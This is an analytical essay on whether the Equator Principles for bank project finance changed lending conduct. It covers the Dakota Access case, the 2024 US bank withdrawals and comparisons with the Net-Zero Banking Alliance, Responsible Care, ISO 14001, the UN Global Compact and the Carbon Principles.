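Weber and Acheta's *The Equator Principles* (2016), a working paper for a United Nations Environment Programme inquiry into sustainable finance, draws on 2014 interviews with representatives of six signatories and one NGO. None of the bankers said that adoption had changed how they assessed projects. Weber and Acheta conclude that the Principles mostly codified what project lenders were already doing.

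Six interviews cannot show whether adoption changed what banks financed, and bankers have a reason not to report a change, since it would imply that their bank was laxer before. Still, signatories like to advertise the benefits of membership, so it is notable that none of the six claimed that adoption had changed what their bank financed. The bankers also said that they factor the environmental findings into their lending decisions. The researchers infer from this that signatories do not finance projects that fall short, but their only evidence is what the bankers told them.

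Weber and Acheta also read the reports of all 80 institutions that were members in May 2014 and scored them on seven reporting criteria. Forty-four per cent had reported every year, 92 per cent gave the number of transactions they had screened, and 78 per cent sorted their projects by risk. Only two institutions met all seven criteria. About a third of the projects had no risk category, although most of a bank's duties depend on it. Since most banks did not identify their projects, readers could not match a report to a particular dam or mine.

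### Thirty-seven projects

BankTrack's *Trust Us, We're Equator Banks* (2020) examined 37 projects that signatories had named for their latest reporting year, which ended in 2017 or 2018. It covered all the named projects that met two criteria. They had to be in a high-risk sector, such as oil, gas, hydropower or mining. They also had to be in a non-designated country or in a designated country with a large Indigenous population, such as Australia, Canada or the United States. BankTrack searched online for evidence of a complaints channel and of stakeholder engagement, meaning consultation with the people a project affects. It sent the results to the 30 banks involved, 17 of which commented, and made nine changes.

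BankTrack found evidence of engagement for 18 projects, of a complaints channel for 17, and of neither for 16. It says at least one of the two was missing in 24 projects, or 65 per cent, but its table shows 23.

BankTrack campaigns against many of these banks and was pressing for tougher rules, so it had an interest in a high number. But it published the whole table, so anyone can recount. For six of the 23 projects, banks said the process existed but linked to no evidence, and BankTrack counted it as missing. The recount below separates the projects by risk category and shows how the number changes if those banks were telling the truth.

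| Category, according to the banks | Projects | Both found | One or both missing | Still missing if the banks' assurances are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (highest risk) | 13 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Not known | 18 | 3 | 15 | 13 |
| All | 37 | 14 | 23 | 17 |

The projects known to be in category A look much better than the headline figure. For category B, the Principles require a complaints channel only "as appropriate", so some of the missing channels may not have broken any rule. Most of the gaps are in projects for which BankTrack could not find even a risk category, so the researchers may often have been measuring a lack of disclosure rather than a lack of processes. BankTrack concedes that a process can exist locally without leaving anything online. Several small hydropower schemes in Colombia and Albania had no website, and six of the eight hydropower projects showed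 neither process, while six of the seven mines showed both.

The sample may also make the banks look better than they are, because it contains only projects that clients had allowed them to name. Borrowers who refuse to be named are probably also reluctant to publish their consultation records.

In the second part of *Trust Us, We're Equator Banks*, published that November, Greep (2020) looked more closely at seven of these projects and at two others that BankTrack had campaigned against. This contradicted some of the first review's findings. The first review had found a complaints channel but no engagement at Coral South, an offshore gas project in Mozambique. Greep reports that the company had held six consultation meetings and 14 focus groups, and that the complaints channel was company-wide and did not meet the requirements for a project-level one.

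A project can also have the documents without the process working. The Nachtigal dam in Cameroon, a category A project, had passed on both counts. Local groups told Greep that the consultation meetings were often threatening, and that people who complained to the company never learned that a formal channel existed. Her evidence on how communities felt comes largely from campaign groups, not surveys, so it cannot show how common these experiences were.

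Greep's figures for the Trans Adriatic Pipeline also show why researchers cannot use the number of complaints to measure harm. People filed 663 complaints through the project's channel in Albania and only 43 in Italy. NGOs attributed the low Italian figure to local distrust of the company. A project with no channel would record no complaints.

Neither BankTrack nor Weber and Acheta compared signatories' projects with similar ones that had no signatory among the lenders. Without that comparison, the finding that 23 of 37 projects lacked one of the processes doesn't show whether the Principles helped. They would look useful if 35 of 37 similar projects without signatories lacked one, but useless if only 20 did. In 2020, BankTrack believed that nobody had systematically assessed the implementation of the Principles before, which suggests there was little evidence.

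The 2006 revision extended the Principles to projects costing between US$10 million and US$50 million. A researcher could check whether signatories' projects of that size improved more after 2006 than similar projects financed by other lenders. This comparison would probably understate the effect, because the same revision brought in new IFC standards that may have influenced other lenders too.

### The Dakota Access Pipeline

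The Dakota Access Pipeline is the best-known case of signatories financing a project despite strong local opposition. The pipeline carries crude oil 1,172 miles underground from North Dakota to Illinois. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe objected that the route crossed sacred sites and threatened its drinking water. On 27 July 2016 the tribe sued the US Army Corps of Engineers, arguing that the Corps had ignored these effects. Six days later, 17 banks joined a US$2.5 billion loan to build the pipeline.

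Fourteen of the 17 lenders were signatories, according to Greep's table, including all four lead lenders: Citigroup, Mizuho, Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ and TD Bank. Banks had placed the project in category A. Greep found no sign of a complaints channel and could not find a detailed engagement plan. Four of the 14 signatories did not disclose the loan on the Equator Principles website. The company said it had contacted all interested parties and the route lay outside the tribe's territory. The tribe said the route crossed land it had never given up. In September 2016 the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples said the tribe had been "excluded from consultations at the planning stage".

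Competition from less careful banks does not explain this loan well. If the lenders had taken equal shares, the three banks outside the Principles would have provided only about US$440 million of the US$2.5 billion. The borrower needed the 14 signatories, as the founders had hoped when they asked for a common standard. If the signatories had insisted on more consultation, the company would have had to agree or find most of its money elsewhere.

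Greep calls the lack of the tribe's free, prior and informed consent a clear breach of Principle 5. That is open to dispute, because the United States is a designated country, so the test was compliance with national law. The tribe's lawsuit disputed whether the authorities had complied. If the banks broke the Principles, this was a case of decoupling. If they followed them, the standard itself was too weak to protect the tribe. Greep's account cannot settle which it was, because she did not have the banks' own reviews of the project.

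The case is also weak evidence of how often the Principles fail. Greep included it because BankTrack had campaigned on it, and BankTrack campaigned on it because it went badly. If a bank quietly persuaded its client to reroute a pipeline, there would be no protest or report. Dakota Access is better evidence of what signatories will do when a large loan involves a powerful client and a disputed consultation. Here, none of the four lead lenders treated the tribe's objections as a reason to stay out.

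### Talk that traps the speaker

Decoupling may not last. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment*, used interviews and public documents to follow the stories people told about the Principles. In an early "success" story, rapid growth in membership showed that the Principles were working. Critics answered with a "failure" story, in which banks had signed and carried on as before. Over time, both gave way to a "commitment" story, in which adopting the standard began a gradual and unavoidable process of improvement.

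Haack and colleagues argue that this change of story can alter what firms do. A bank that has publicly claimed to be responsible finds it hard to dismiss evidence that it is not. It responds by promising to do better, which indirectly admits that it fell short and gives critics a new standard to hold it to. Employees may also come to believe what their employer says about itself. In this way, firms "'talk' themselves into corrective measures". The paper offers "tentative evidence" that the hypocrisy is temporary.

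The history of the rules gives them some support. In 2003 the founders left out a reporting requirement, a compliance check and a secretariat, despite campaigners' complaints, but all three were added later in some form. The signatories have been much less willing to accept other demands, as the Equator Principles Association's *Open Response to BankTrack and Colleagues* shows in its reply on financing high-risk sectors.

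| What campaigners wanted | What the signatories did |
|---|---|
| Public reporting | Annual reports, with project names since 2013 if the client agrees |
| A secretariat | An association from 2010, and now an Office |
| A check on compliance | Independent reviews that each bank undertakes for itself |
| Better access to project data | A public database from 2021 |
| Stronger protection for Indigenous peoples after Dakota Access | In designated countries, a duty to consider the IFC standards as guidance |
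| A complaints body for the whole scheme | A promise to consider it, then a refusal |
| No finance for new fossil fuel projects | Each bank sets its own "risk appetite" |

The signatories mostly conceded measures that make their conduct more visible, and resisted those that would let an outsider judge a loan or would rule out a whole class of business. Greater visibility helps critics, since BankTrack could carry out its 2020 review only because banks had published project names. But the signatories retreated, with few apparent consequences, from their 2019 promise to consider a complaints body.

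A simpler possible explanation for the concessions is that the banks were responding to pressure rather than to their own earlier statements. BankTrack says its campaign after Dakota Access was instrumental in bringing about the revision that produced EP4. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know whether banks kept improving after campaigners stopped pressing them.

The theory fits the evidence about rules better than the evidence about conduct. The longest-standing members should have been the most committed, and Weber and Acheta found that they reported better than newer ones. But larger banks also reported better, and the researchers tested size and length of membership separately, so the longest-standing members may have reported better because they were bigger and under closer scrutiny. Citigroup had helped write the Principles and had been a member for 13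 years when it became a lead lender to Dakota Access.

The change of story also doesn't prove a change in conduct, because a bank can say it is on a journey whether or not it intends to improve. Haack and colleagues recorded what people said about the Principles, but testing the theory would take repeated audits of projects. BankTrack's review could serve as the starting point, now that the public database makes it easier to repeat. Even if banks do become bound by what they say, this lasts only while they remain members.

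## What the withdrawals show

In early 2024, JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, four of the biggest American banks, gave up their membership. By 5 March they were off the official list of signatories. Citi had helped write the Principles and had called itself a "founding signatory" in earlier reports, according to the Sierra Club's *Big 4 US Banks Abandon Standards to Protect Environment and Communities* (2024).

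Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a member bank runs the checks out of conviction, habit or concern for its image. Its behaviour when it leaves gives some clues. If managers take a norm for granted, dropping it should be hard, because they have to retrain staff, rewrite contracts and defend the change to colleagues who thought the old way was right. Giving up a membership held only for image is much easier. But a bank can leave the code and keep the norm, so we learn little from its departure until we know what it did afterwards.

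### What the four banks said

Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024), reporting for Reuters, asked the banks about their departures. All four said the Principles would continue to inform them.

| Bank | Reason for leaving | Promise about its lending |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | The organisation's restructuring | Its commitment to best practice "has not changed" |
| Wells Fargo | The organisation's restructuring | To consider the Principles in project finance "where we deem appropriate" |
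| JPMorgan Chase | Its own experts and processes make membership unnecessary | To keep its in-house standards aligned with the Principles |
| Bank of America | None given | To keep the Principles' objectives in its risk policy |

Finnemore and Sikkink suggested judging a norm by how people justify departing from it, and by that test these replies are mildly encouraging. No bank called the checks useless or too expensive, and each said it would keep considering environmental and social risk. But the new promises are weaker than the old ones. A signatory must apply the Principles to every loan in scope, whereas Wells Fargo will consider them when it sees fit. The four banks also no longer have to report annually, obtain independent reviews or refuse to lend to borrowers who will not comply.

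JPMorgan and Bank of America both stressed their independence as well. JPMorgan's spokesperson said the bank was "never bound by third-party dictates or approvals". That assurance does not help people affected by projects such as dams, so the bank was probably addressing politicians at home.

### New rules and political pressure

On 1 January 2024 a new British company, Equator Principles Limited, replaced the old association, and members had to become signatories under the new arrangements. FMO (2024), the Dutch development bank, announced its own exit the next day and called the change a "logical moment" to reassess its membership, which dated from 2005. It said that European and national regulation increasingly covered the same issues, and that it preferred to work on common standards with other European development lenders. It said it would still apply the IFC standards to its higher-risk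 deals, whether or not they were project finance.

The FMO case shows that the new rules could prompt a bank to leave without any pressure from American politicians. Before 2024, a member could stay by doing nothing, but under the new rules somebody had to ask senior managers and lawyers whether to sign, which gave doubters a chance to object. The current rules also require a banking group to sign as a whole unless a subsidiary has its own brand and runs itself, which is a larger commitment for a bank like Citi than for a small lender. Neither Citi nor Wells Fargo told Reuters which part of the restructuring had mattered to it.

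American politics is the other possible explanation for the withdrawals. Republican politicians had been suggesting that companies might breach antitrust law by taking part in joint environmental initiatives. Saldinger (2024), in *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group*, reported both the rule changes and the political pressure as background to the exits.

The record documents the new rules, the political pressure, the timing of the exits and the banks' statements. It does not establish that the pressure caused the exits, but that is a reasonable inference. The new rules applied to every member, yet four of the largest American banks left at about the same time while most European and Asian members stayed. The banks' emphasis on independence also fits a worry about antitrust. But the pressure had begun before 2024, and the four banks had stayed through it. Both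 the pattern of exits and their timing would make sense if the new rules forced a decision and politics then influenced it, but none of the four banks gave Reuters that explanation.

### Did their lending change?

When the four banks left, they no longer had to report on their loans under the Principles, and those reports had been the easiest way to check their promises. No published study seems to compare their project loans before and after March 2024.

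The remaining signatories' figures offer some indirect evidence that they did not run short of business. Equator Principles (2025) announced that the number of deals covered by the Principles that reached financial close rose by 25 per cent in 2024, and presented this as a sign of growing adoption. Membership fell that year, so a busier market is the likelier explanation. NatWest Group's *Equator Principles* reports 28 deals in 2024, 12 of them in the United States, and 45 in 2025, 20 of them in the United States. American borrowers were therefore still willing to accept a signatory's conditions after the largest domestic banks had left.

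Those conditions are lighter in the United States, a designated country, than in most of the world, so a former signatory and a current one might handle an American solar farm in much the same way. The difference would show up in, for example, a loan for a mine in a poor country, made without any signatory among the lenders. A researcher checking whether the four banks had lowered their standards should start with such loans.

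### Who left and who joined

BankTrack reports 138 signatories before the departures, while FMO reported 140 in January 2024. Later counts come from ING's *Equator Principles*, UK Export Finance's *UKEF's implementation of the Equator Principles* (2025) and Mizuho's *Management and future development of the Equator Principles Limited*. The new members are those announced on the Equator Principles news pages.

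| Year | Signatories | New members |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 140 in January (FMO); 128 during the year (ING) | BNDE (Senegal), Davivienda and Banco de Bogotá (Colombia) |
| 2025 | 130 in June (UK Export Finance) and August (Mizuho) | Bank of Kaohsiung (Taiwan), Bpifrance Assurance Export (France), Commerzbank (Germany), Garanti BBVA (Turkey) |
| 2026 | 126 in June (BankTrack) | EKN (Sweden), in September |

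EKN's arrival would bring the total to 127 members if nobody has left since. Net Zero Investor's *Nordea exits environmental project finance network* reports ten voluntary exits in 2024, twice as many as in 2023. Ten exits and three arrivals would have reduced membership from 140 to 133, so either some names came off the list for other reasons, such as mergers, or the sources used counts from different dates. The list is therefore a poor guide to how many banks chose to leave.

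The number of signatories is a poor guide to how much lending the scheme lost, because JPMorgan and Senegal's national development bank each count as one. ING, which chairs the steering committee, says members still provide most of the world's international project finance debt. But estimates of market coverage have often counted a whole deal if a single signatory helped to arrange it, so four large lenders could leave with little effect on the total.

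Two of the smaller exits show how differently banks can treat membership. Bank of Kaohsiung signed in March 2025 and had left by April 2026, within the usual probation period of around 18 months. Nordea, the largest Nordic bank, left in April 2026 after more than 18 years. Nordea said it had joined when outside voluntary commitments set the industry standard, and that its own credit process now covered the same concerns.

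Nordea's explanation fits a bank that had internalized the norm, but also one that had come to find membership a nuisance. Its reporting for 2025 supports the second reading, since it lists only one project finance deal, in the lowest risk category. Nordea was paying the annual fee and meeting the review and reporting duties for very little lending. But there is no sign that its environmental policies collapsed after it left. *Nordea's new policy stands apart from European banks support for LNG expansion* (2026), published in July by the campaign group Reclaim Finance, compares the bank favourably with its European rivals.

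### Why the other signatories stayed

In the simplest threshold model, the loss of one early adopter can set off departures until almost nobody is left. Citi, a founder, left along with three other large banks, but about nine-tenths of the members stayed. Attendance at the annual meeting was unchanged, with 60 signatories in Washington in November 2023 and 60 in Madrid a year later, according to the Equator Principles news page.

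One possible reason is that banks pay most attention to banks like themselves. Suppose there are ten banks, six European and four American, and each stays only while at least six of the other nine are members. If the four Americans leave, each European bank sees only five other members, so it leaves too. But if each bank looks only at its own region and stays while at least half of the other banks there are members, all six Europeans stay. The Equator Principles look more like the second case. Political pressure in the United States had no obvious effect on banks in Bogotá or Frankfurt, and banks in both cities joined after the American banks left.

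The Principles also have a commercial use that does not depend on American membership. Mizuho, a signatory since 2003, says that applying them has become an important competitive factor for banks that want to be lead arrangers. Senegal's BNDE, which became a full signatory in September 2026, says this status makes it easier to obtain credit lines that require strict environmental and social standards (allAfrica, *La Bnde devient signataire des Equator Principles*). Both banks are advertising their own membership, so their claims deserve some scepticism. But the BNDE describes a specific benefit, which would remain after Citi's departure as long as the BNDE's lenders still cared about the standards.

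How the American banks left may also have mattered. If Citi had left and begun to advertise loans without impact assessments, the remaining members would have faced the kind of competition that lost ABN Amro its Venezuelan deal. Instead, Citi promised to carry on as before, and whether or not it kept that promise, the signatories had no visible reason to expect to lose business to it.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

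The same four banks were also members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA), a UN-backed group launched in 2021. Its members aimed to align their lending, investment and capital markets business with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The alliance grew much faster than the Equator Principles. BusinessGreen's *Watch for these signs on whether banks remain serious about net zero* gives 43 member banks in 2021. By January 2025 the alliance had members in dozens of countries, according to the Sierra Club's *Regardless of Net-Zero Alliance Membership* (2025).

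According to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*, Bloomberg reported in 2022 that several large American banks, including JPMorgan and Bank of America, were already threatening to leave over stricter enforcement of climate targets. The alliance then made clear that it would not impose additional requirements. The threat alone appears to have stopped the alliance from tightening its rules.

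Citi, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo left the alliance anyway in December 2024, followed by Morgan Stanley on 2 January 2025 and JPMorgan five days later. After that, the alliance had only three American members, all small. The six large banks gave no official reasons. The timing, in the weeks before Donald Trump's inauguration, suggests political motives, as do events in Texas. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, had been reviewing four of the banks over an alleged boycott of the oil and gas industry, which Texas law forbids. Hours after JPMorgan left, his office announced that it would close all four reviews. This does not prove why the banks left, but leaving coincided with a concrete benefit. The banks that left the Equator Principles had no reported benefit of this kind.

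The banks could also leave the alliance and still take part in GFANZ, the wider climate finance group it belonged to. Just as the banks were leaving, GFANZ dropped its requirement that participants be members of one of its sector alliances, so a bank could attend its meetings without accepting the alliance's obligations. Citi said it would concentrate on GFANZ instead.

In 2025 the alliance retreated from its requirement that members align with a limit of 1.5°C of warming. ESG News' *Net Zero Banking Alliance Eases Climate Rules, Retreats from 1.5°C Target* reports that the alliance's leaders described this as a move from setting targets to implementing them, with more guidance and webinars. Later that year the alliance decided to shut down, which Net Zero Investor's *Out of sight, out of line* mentions as background to the banking sector's stalled progress.

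In its annual report for 2024, BankTrack says the wider abandonment of banks' pledges began with the Equator exits that spring. The order of events is right, and the four banks may have learned from the mild reaction to leaving the Equator Principles that they could withstand leaving a second commitment. Political pressure, which grew through an election year, could also have caused both exits without one leading to the other.

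In January 2025 the Sierra Club noted that all six banks still had their own net-zero commitments, which had not changed as a result of leaving. The TPI Global Climate Transition Centre at the London School of Economics (LSE) assesses 36 of the world's largest banks each year. Its 2026 report, as summarised by Asianet Newsable, lists Wells Fargo, Royal Bank of Canada and Scotiabank among the banks that have withdrawn their emissions targets for particular sectors. Wells Fargo therefore dropped part of its commitment less than two years after leaving.

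This is a reason to doubt that "informed by" will keep its meaning, particularly at Wells Fargo, whose promise about the Principles was already the loosest of the four. But this is one bank, and an emissions target differs from a loan procedure. Royal Bank of Canada had stayed in the Principles when the American banks left in March 2024, so a bank can abandon climate targets without leaving the Principles.

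The LSE researchers found the same weakening across the sector. Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026) reports that the assessed banks had lowered their overall ambition over three years, some had cancelled commitments, and none had set a new 2030 target this year. Thirty of the 36 banks called climate a key risk, but only seven disclosed the accounting assumptions behind their estimates of that risk.

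### Why one scheme shrank and the other closed

The two schemes had several of the same members and faced the same political climate, but they asked for very different things.

| | Equator Principles | Net-Zero Banking Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Individual projects | Lending, investment and capital markets business |
| Main cost | Checks, many of them paid for by the borrower | Possible changes to which industries and clients a bank serves |
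| Fossil fuels | Allowed if the project meets the standard | In conflict with the goal unless emissions fall |
| Place in daily work | Impact assessments and loan contracts | Portfolio targets and annual disclosures |
| Commercial use | Helps to win some roles and funding | Mainly reputation |

Cost and scope probably explain much of the difference. A bank can apply the Principles without changing most of its business, because project finance is only a small part of it. A net-zero commitment also covers general loans and bond issues for oil companies, and it sets dated targets. Anyone can see when a bank misses a published 2030 target, whereas a badly handled consultation near one dam may never become public.

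The Principles were also a less obvious political target. The signatories' refusal to rule out fossil fuel projects disappointed campaigners, but it gave banks an answer when politicians accused them of conspiring against oil. That answer offers limited protection, since the four American banks left anyway.

Daily use is harder to measure and may matter more. Signatories use the Principles to settle the terms of each project loan, and their syndicate partners expect this. If the Equator Principles office closed, lenders would still need to agree on the impact assessment for their next dam, and many would presumably keep using the IFC standards. The alliance's targets did not have the same role in loan negotiations. No borrower or co-lender needed a bank to be a member to close a deal, so banks had little reason to stay once politicians began to attack membership.

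The alliance's history also suggests that relaxing the rules cannot save a scheme whose members mainly want the reputation it gives them. The alliance gave up stricter enforcement in 2022 and its temperature requirement in 2025, and each concession made membership less distinctive. The Principles were undemanding in some ways from the start, but they continued to serve a practical purpose.

Law explains some of what remains. European banks scored best in the LSE assessment, partly because EU rules require them to disclose the emissions they finance and their exposure to high-emission sectors. These rules apply whether or not a bank belongs to an alliance. FMO cited the growing reach of such regulation as a reason for leaving the Principles.

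## Voluntary codes in other industries

The Equator Principles survived the loss of four large American banks, whereas the Net-Zero Banking Alliance closed within a year of losing its largest American members. These two schemes had many of the same members, so they are weak evidence about voluntary codes in general. Other industries offer more cases, but a casual choice of cases will mislead, because codes that spread are studied and documented far more than codes that a few firms sign and then stop mentioning.

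Nobody can tell how much the campaigns or the IFC's help mattered to the spread of the Equator Principles without knowing how often codes with similar beginnings failed. Suppose forty industries each write a code, and campaigners target thirty of them. The code spreads in nine of the thirty targeted industries and in three of the other ten. The rate is 30 per cent in both groups, so campaigns make no difference. But a researcher who studies only the twelve codes that spread will find that nine came from targeted industries, and may conclude that campaigns make codes succeed.

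Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Evidence from these industries may not apply to an industry that people trust.

### Responsible Care in the American chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls showed that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one company from another. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes how the whole industry often suffers when firms fail to regulate themselves.

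In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied roughly 1,500 firms, of which about 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members made up only about a tenth of the firms but owned about a third of the plants. As with the Equator Principles, a small share of firms accounted for a large share of the business.

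Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop date the first version of Responsible Care to the mid-1980s and report that the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions by 2000. Other sectors, including electricity, based programmes on the code.

The American programme had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet the pollution-prevention requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each year, members assessed their own progress and their chief executives signed the results, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme but had never done so.

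There were still reasons to expect membership to improve conduct. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where a lagging chief executive might feel embarrassed in front of the others and engineers could share what worked. But membership could also have made conduct worse. If outsiders cannot tell clean members from dirty ones, a dirty firm that joins gains some protection from critics and has less reason to clean up.

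King and Lenox tested these possibilities with the Toxics Release Inventory, a register of the toxic chemicals that American plants report releasing. They used data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level.

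Chemical firms were more likely to be members if they were larger, better known or more specialised, or if they polluted more than others of their size and type. King and Lenox caution that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

The main question was whether members' scores improved faster after 1990. The estimates below are in standard deviations of the pollution scores, and a negative number means that members improved less each year than non-members did.

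| Comparison | Firms | Individual plants |
|---|---|---|
| Members with non-members | −0.045 | −0.021 |
| Each firm or plant with itself, in and out of the programme | −0.070 (not statistically significant) | −0.009 (not statistically significant) |

The comparison with non-members suggests that members of Responsible Care improved slightly more slowly. The other comparison removes fixed differences between firms, but it can estimate the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. The data therefore provide no evidence that Responsible Care sped up its members' improvement, and only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

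King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the launch. After 1989, the average annual cut in toxic emissions grew by about 11 percentage points among firms outside the programme and by less than two among members. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so anyone who looked only at the total could easily have credited Responsible Care with the drop. The reviews of Equator projects included no comparison of this kind.

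Responsible Care may have had an effect that doesn't show up in this comparison. King and Lenox suggest that the programme could have drawn critics' attention to non-members, prompting them to cut their emissions. They also measured only toxic releases, although the codes covered worker safety and emergency planning too. Their models explain only a small part of the variation in improvement, partly because emissions tend to fall in steps when a plant installs new equipment.

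American nuclear power operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the institute. The institute twice passed its assessment to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Chemical companies that ignored Responsible Care faced no comparable threat from a regulator.

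The chemical industry later tightened the rules of Responsible Care, its voluntary code. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman answered King and Lenox's findings by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. He also noted that the World Summit in Johannesburg had formally recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative, which suggests that a code's reputation may depend little on its measured results. Basta, writing in the trade press, called compulsory compliance and audits remarkable for a programme that some argue began as a way to head off regulation. According to King in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. Their data end in 1996,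 so they cannot show whether the audits reduced pollution.

### ISO 14001 and its spread through trade

The International Organization for Standardization adopted ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, in 1996. A certified organisation must have an environmental policy, set targets, monitor its progress, correct problems and review the whole system. Like Responsible Care, the standard covers procedures and sets no pollution limits, although it requires a commitment to comply with the law. Under ISO 14001, unlike Responsible Care, an outside auditor can check and certify the system. Certification costs range from US$50,000 for a small firm to more than US$200,000 for a larger one.

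*An Institutional Perspective on the Diffusion of International Management System Standards* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho) tracks the spread of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, across 139 countries from 1996 to 2006. Certifications reached nearly 40,000 by 2001, and 129,199 organisations in 140 countries were certified by 2006, which implies growth of about 26 per cent a year. Western Europe had 44 per cent of the certified sites, the Far East 41 per cent and the United States only 4 per cent. More than half the world's countries had adopted the standard by 2001, but that count does not measure how many firms in each country had done so.

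In the early years, certification spread faster in countries with governments committed to environmental protection, an active civil society and relatively few law firms per head. These associations weakened after 2000. Trade relations and the number of firms that already had ISO 9000, the same organisation's quality standard, predicted adoption in both periods. Geographical proximity predicted it only after 2000.

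Law firms are also a factor in certification, plausibly because an environmental audit creates documents that an opposing lawyer can use. Certification would then look riskier in countries where people sue more often. Some bankers had similar worries about the legal consequences of the Equator Principles.

This sequence resembles the norm life cycle more closely than the history of the Equator Principles does, because pressure at home faded while ties abroad kept their influence. But trade is an ambiguous kind of peer influence, because country-level data cannot separate a wish to look respectable from a wish to keep customers. A parts maker in Thailand might get certified because its customers in Germany ask for a certificate, even if its managers do not care about their reputation.

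There is better evidence that ISO 14001 has an effect than that Responsible Care does. Prakash and Potoski found that firms certified under ISO 14001 polluted less, and the outside audit may be why. However, firms choose whether to certify, and those that already manage their pollution well may be more likely to do so because they can pass an audit more cheaply. Delmas and Montes-Sancho note that the standard loses its value as a signal where outsiders regard it as a procedural smokescreen.

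### The UN Global Compact

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 1999, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan invited business leaders to join a "global compact" with the United Nations. Participating companies now endorse ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and report each year on their progress. *A Clear Blue Sky for Corporations* (Schönbeck 2012), a master's thesis in international relations, examines why the principles are not binding.

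A UN commission had tried to write a code of conduct for multinational companies in the 1970s, but the two sides could not agree because developing countries wanted binding rules and rich market economies refused them. Annan's proposal avoided this dispute because it was entirely voluntary, though many developing countries still objected.

Drawing on earlier research, Schönbeck argues that accountability requires standards, information and sanctions, and finds that the UN Global Compact has only the first two. Thousands of companies have joined. The Compact's office removes companies that stop filing reports, but there is no penalty for misconduct that a report might reveal. Activists call the result "bluewashing", in which companies use their association with the UN, whose flag is blue, to cover up misconduct. The Equator Principles also penalized failure to report but not misconduct.

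It is hard to measure whether the Compact changed conduct. King and Lenox could use a public register of toxic releases, but there is no similar register of how well companies respect human rights. The principles are also so broad that many companies could sign them without changing anything. This probably helped the Compact grow, but it also makes the number of participants weak evidence that companies accept the norms.

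### The Carbon Principles

In 2006 TXU, a Texas power company, announced plans to build 11 coal plants, and Citi, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley provided US$11 billion in initial finance, according to Rainforest Action Network's *The Principle Matter*. Rainforest Action Network and its allies campaigned against the lenders. In February 2007 two private equity firms agreed to buy TXU and said they would suspend eight of the plants. That spring Citi, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley began discussing a common standard for coal finance, and on 4 February 2008 they launched the Carbon Principles.

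Morgan Stanley's *Leading Wall Street Banks Establish The Carbon Principles* (2008) attributes the initiative to uncertainty over climate policy. Ball (2008), in *Wall Street Shows Skepticism Over Coal*, reported that the three banks expected the US government to cap power plants' emissions within a few years. A cap could make a new coal plant unprofitable before it had repaid its loans. The banks were preparing for a law, whereas the firms Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett describe volunteer to prevent one.

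The Carbon Principles began much as the Equator Principles had. Campaigners had targeted Citi over the issues behind both codes, and both followed a deal that had gone badly for a founding bank. But the banks drafting the Carbon Principles had no equivalent of the IFC standards to copy. Pamela Flaherty, the Citi executive responsible for its Equator work, said in IJGlobal's *Carbon Principles* that they "had to start from scratch".

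The rules applied to coal plants of more than 200 megawatts in the United States. A bank had to ask its client whether it had considered energy efficiency and renewable power, and whether the plant could bear future carbon costs. The rules covered corporate loans and bonds as well as project finance, so they were broader than the Equator Principles at the time. But they set no ceiling on emissions and did not require a bank to refuse any client.

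Bank of America, Credit Suisse and Wells Fargo joined the Carbon Principles within about five months. According to Rainforest Action Network's *New report finds bank Carbon Principles did not curb financing of coal* (2011), there were still only six signatories in January 2011. But those six were among the seven biggest providers of loans and bond underwriting to the American electricity sector, and handled more than 55 per cent of the US$125 billion it raised between August 2008 and June 2010.

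The founders of the Equator Principles held 30 per cent of their market. The Carbon Principles started with a much larger share of theirs but gained no members for two and a half years, which casts doubt on market share as the explanation for the Equator Principles' rapid spread. If there is a tipping point in the share of lending a code covers, passing it was not enough to make the Carbon Principles spread.

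The type of finance may explain the difference. One signatory to the Equator Principles could extend its checks to a whole lending syndicate, but a power company that disliked the Carbon Principles could issue its next bond through another bank. The founders of the Carbon Principles had not taken part in any of the three project financings for American coal plants that had closed by the launch, so other lenders had little reason to think they needed the founders' participation. There was also less business to attract new members, because local opposition and rising costs had already stopped many planned plants.

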